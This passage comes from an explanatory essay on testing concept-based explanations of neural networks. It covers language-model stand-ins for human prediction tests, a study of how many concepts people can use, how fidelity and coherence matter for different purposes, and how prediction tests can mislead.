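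They take this as a sign that the explanations help on harder tasks, but some of the gain may come from the stand-in working out what the labels mean. If the important words for "Class_0" are "surgery" and "scalpel", the stand-in can guess that the class is "surgeon" and then classify the texts in its own way. Example predictions give the same clue, which would explain why the gain was smaller with them. Adding the important concepts for each text didn't help further.

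Some of the tests were also repeated with two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 as stand-ins. With all three stand-ins, NMF came first, and PCA and SVD came below single neurons. But on this smaller set of tests, PCA did slightly better than no explanation with every stand-in, so the finding that PCA's concepts are worse than no explanation is uncertain. All three stand-ins are also 2024 models, and the task might be even easier for a more capable model without the explanation.

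Agreement between language models doesn't show that people would agree with them. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which results from language models correlated with results from people, but they acknowledge having no proof that people would rank these methods in the same order. The test is therefore a cheap way (about seven dollars for the main set of runs) to choose which methods to try on people.

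### How many concepts can people use?

A language model can process a list of 100 concepts without fatigue. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how people cope with longer lists by giving three groups 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class and no concepts.

| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct predictions |
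|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images only | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

They then showed participants how often explanations of different lengths matched the network's predictions, and asked which length they preferred. The most popular choice was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend an upper limit of 32 concepts.

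This limit depends mostly on what people said they preferred, since nobody did the recognition task with more than 32 concepts. Recognition began falling well before that point, so 32 looks more like a maximum than a number to aim for. Akpudo and colleagues still cite the study as their reason for giving TraNCE 32 concepts per class. The limit also makes splitting less attractive, since splitting every vector in a list of 20 would produce at least 40 concepts.

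### Different purposes

Fidelity should come first when the goal is to find faults. A developer needs to know about the cars, and an odd mixture of prototypes may be the first sign that something is wrong. Sullivan suggests that a probable reason can be good enough for debugging, because the developer can then test it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that developers would accept a more complicated explanation if it were more accurate, but their participants had little experience of machine learning, so the study couldn't check this.

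Someone who wants to know why a system rejected their application needs the actual reason for that decision, as Sullivan points out, and probably can't run further tests. High average fidelity isn't enough if the explanation is wrong about their case, and an accurate list of vectors is no use if they can't tell what the vectors mean. The explanation therefore needs to meet a minimum level of both fidelity and coherence, and to list only a few concepts.

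Discarding incoherent concepts would be a mistake when the aim is to discover what a network has learned, because the network may group things in ways that people don't. Coherence still helps researchers decide which concepts they can name with confidence. If the aim is to learn about the world through the network, neither criterion is enough. Oh describes a study of type 2 diabetes in which explanations of a network led researchers to suspect that fat cells lie closer to the insulin-producing islets in patients' pancreases. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the association statistically. Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that such outside evidence is essential. Even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can only suggest hypotheses about how the world works.

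### Where a use test can mislead

Prediction tests are closest to the second purpose, helping users, but a good score doesn't prove that people understand the network. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, people who saw only example images predicted the network's output nearly as well as those who saw concepts, although the images came with no explanation of how the network worked. Jacovi and colleagues note that such a test detects contradictions only in the final decision. A person who correctly predicts "surgeon" for the wrong reason will still pass.

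People can also choose a method because users like its explanations. Sullivan warns of "explanation hacking", in which someone uses the flexibility of explanation methods to show only results that users find agreeable. Prediction tests are harder to manipulate than satisfaction ratings, but their results still depend on which inputs the tester chooses.

Suppose the tester uses 95 photographs of cats and five of cars, and the network gives every one a score of 10. A reader with the "cat face" explanation will predict 95 of the 100 scores correctly, so the explanation will look excellent. With 50 of each, the same reader will get half of them wrong. Poché and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing texts so that the classifier had got half of them wrong. To catch an omission like the cars, a tester has to include photographs of cars, and may not know to do so without a fidelity test on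 a wider range of images.
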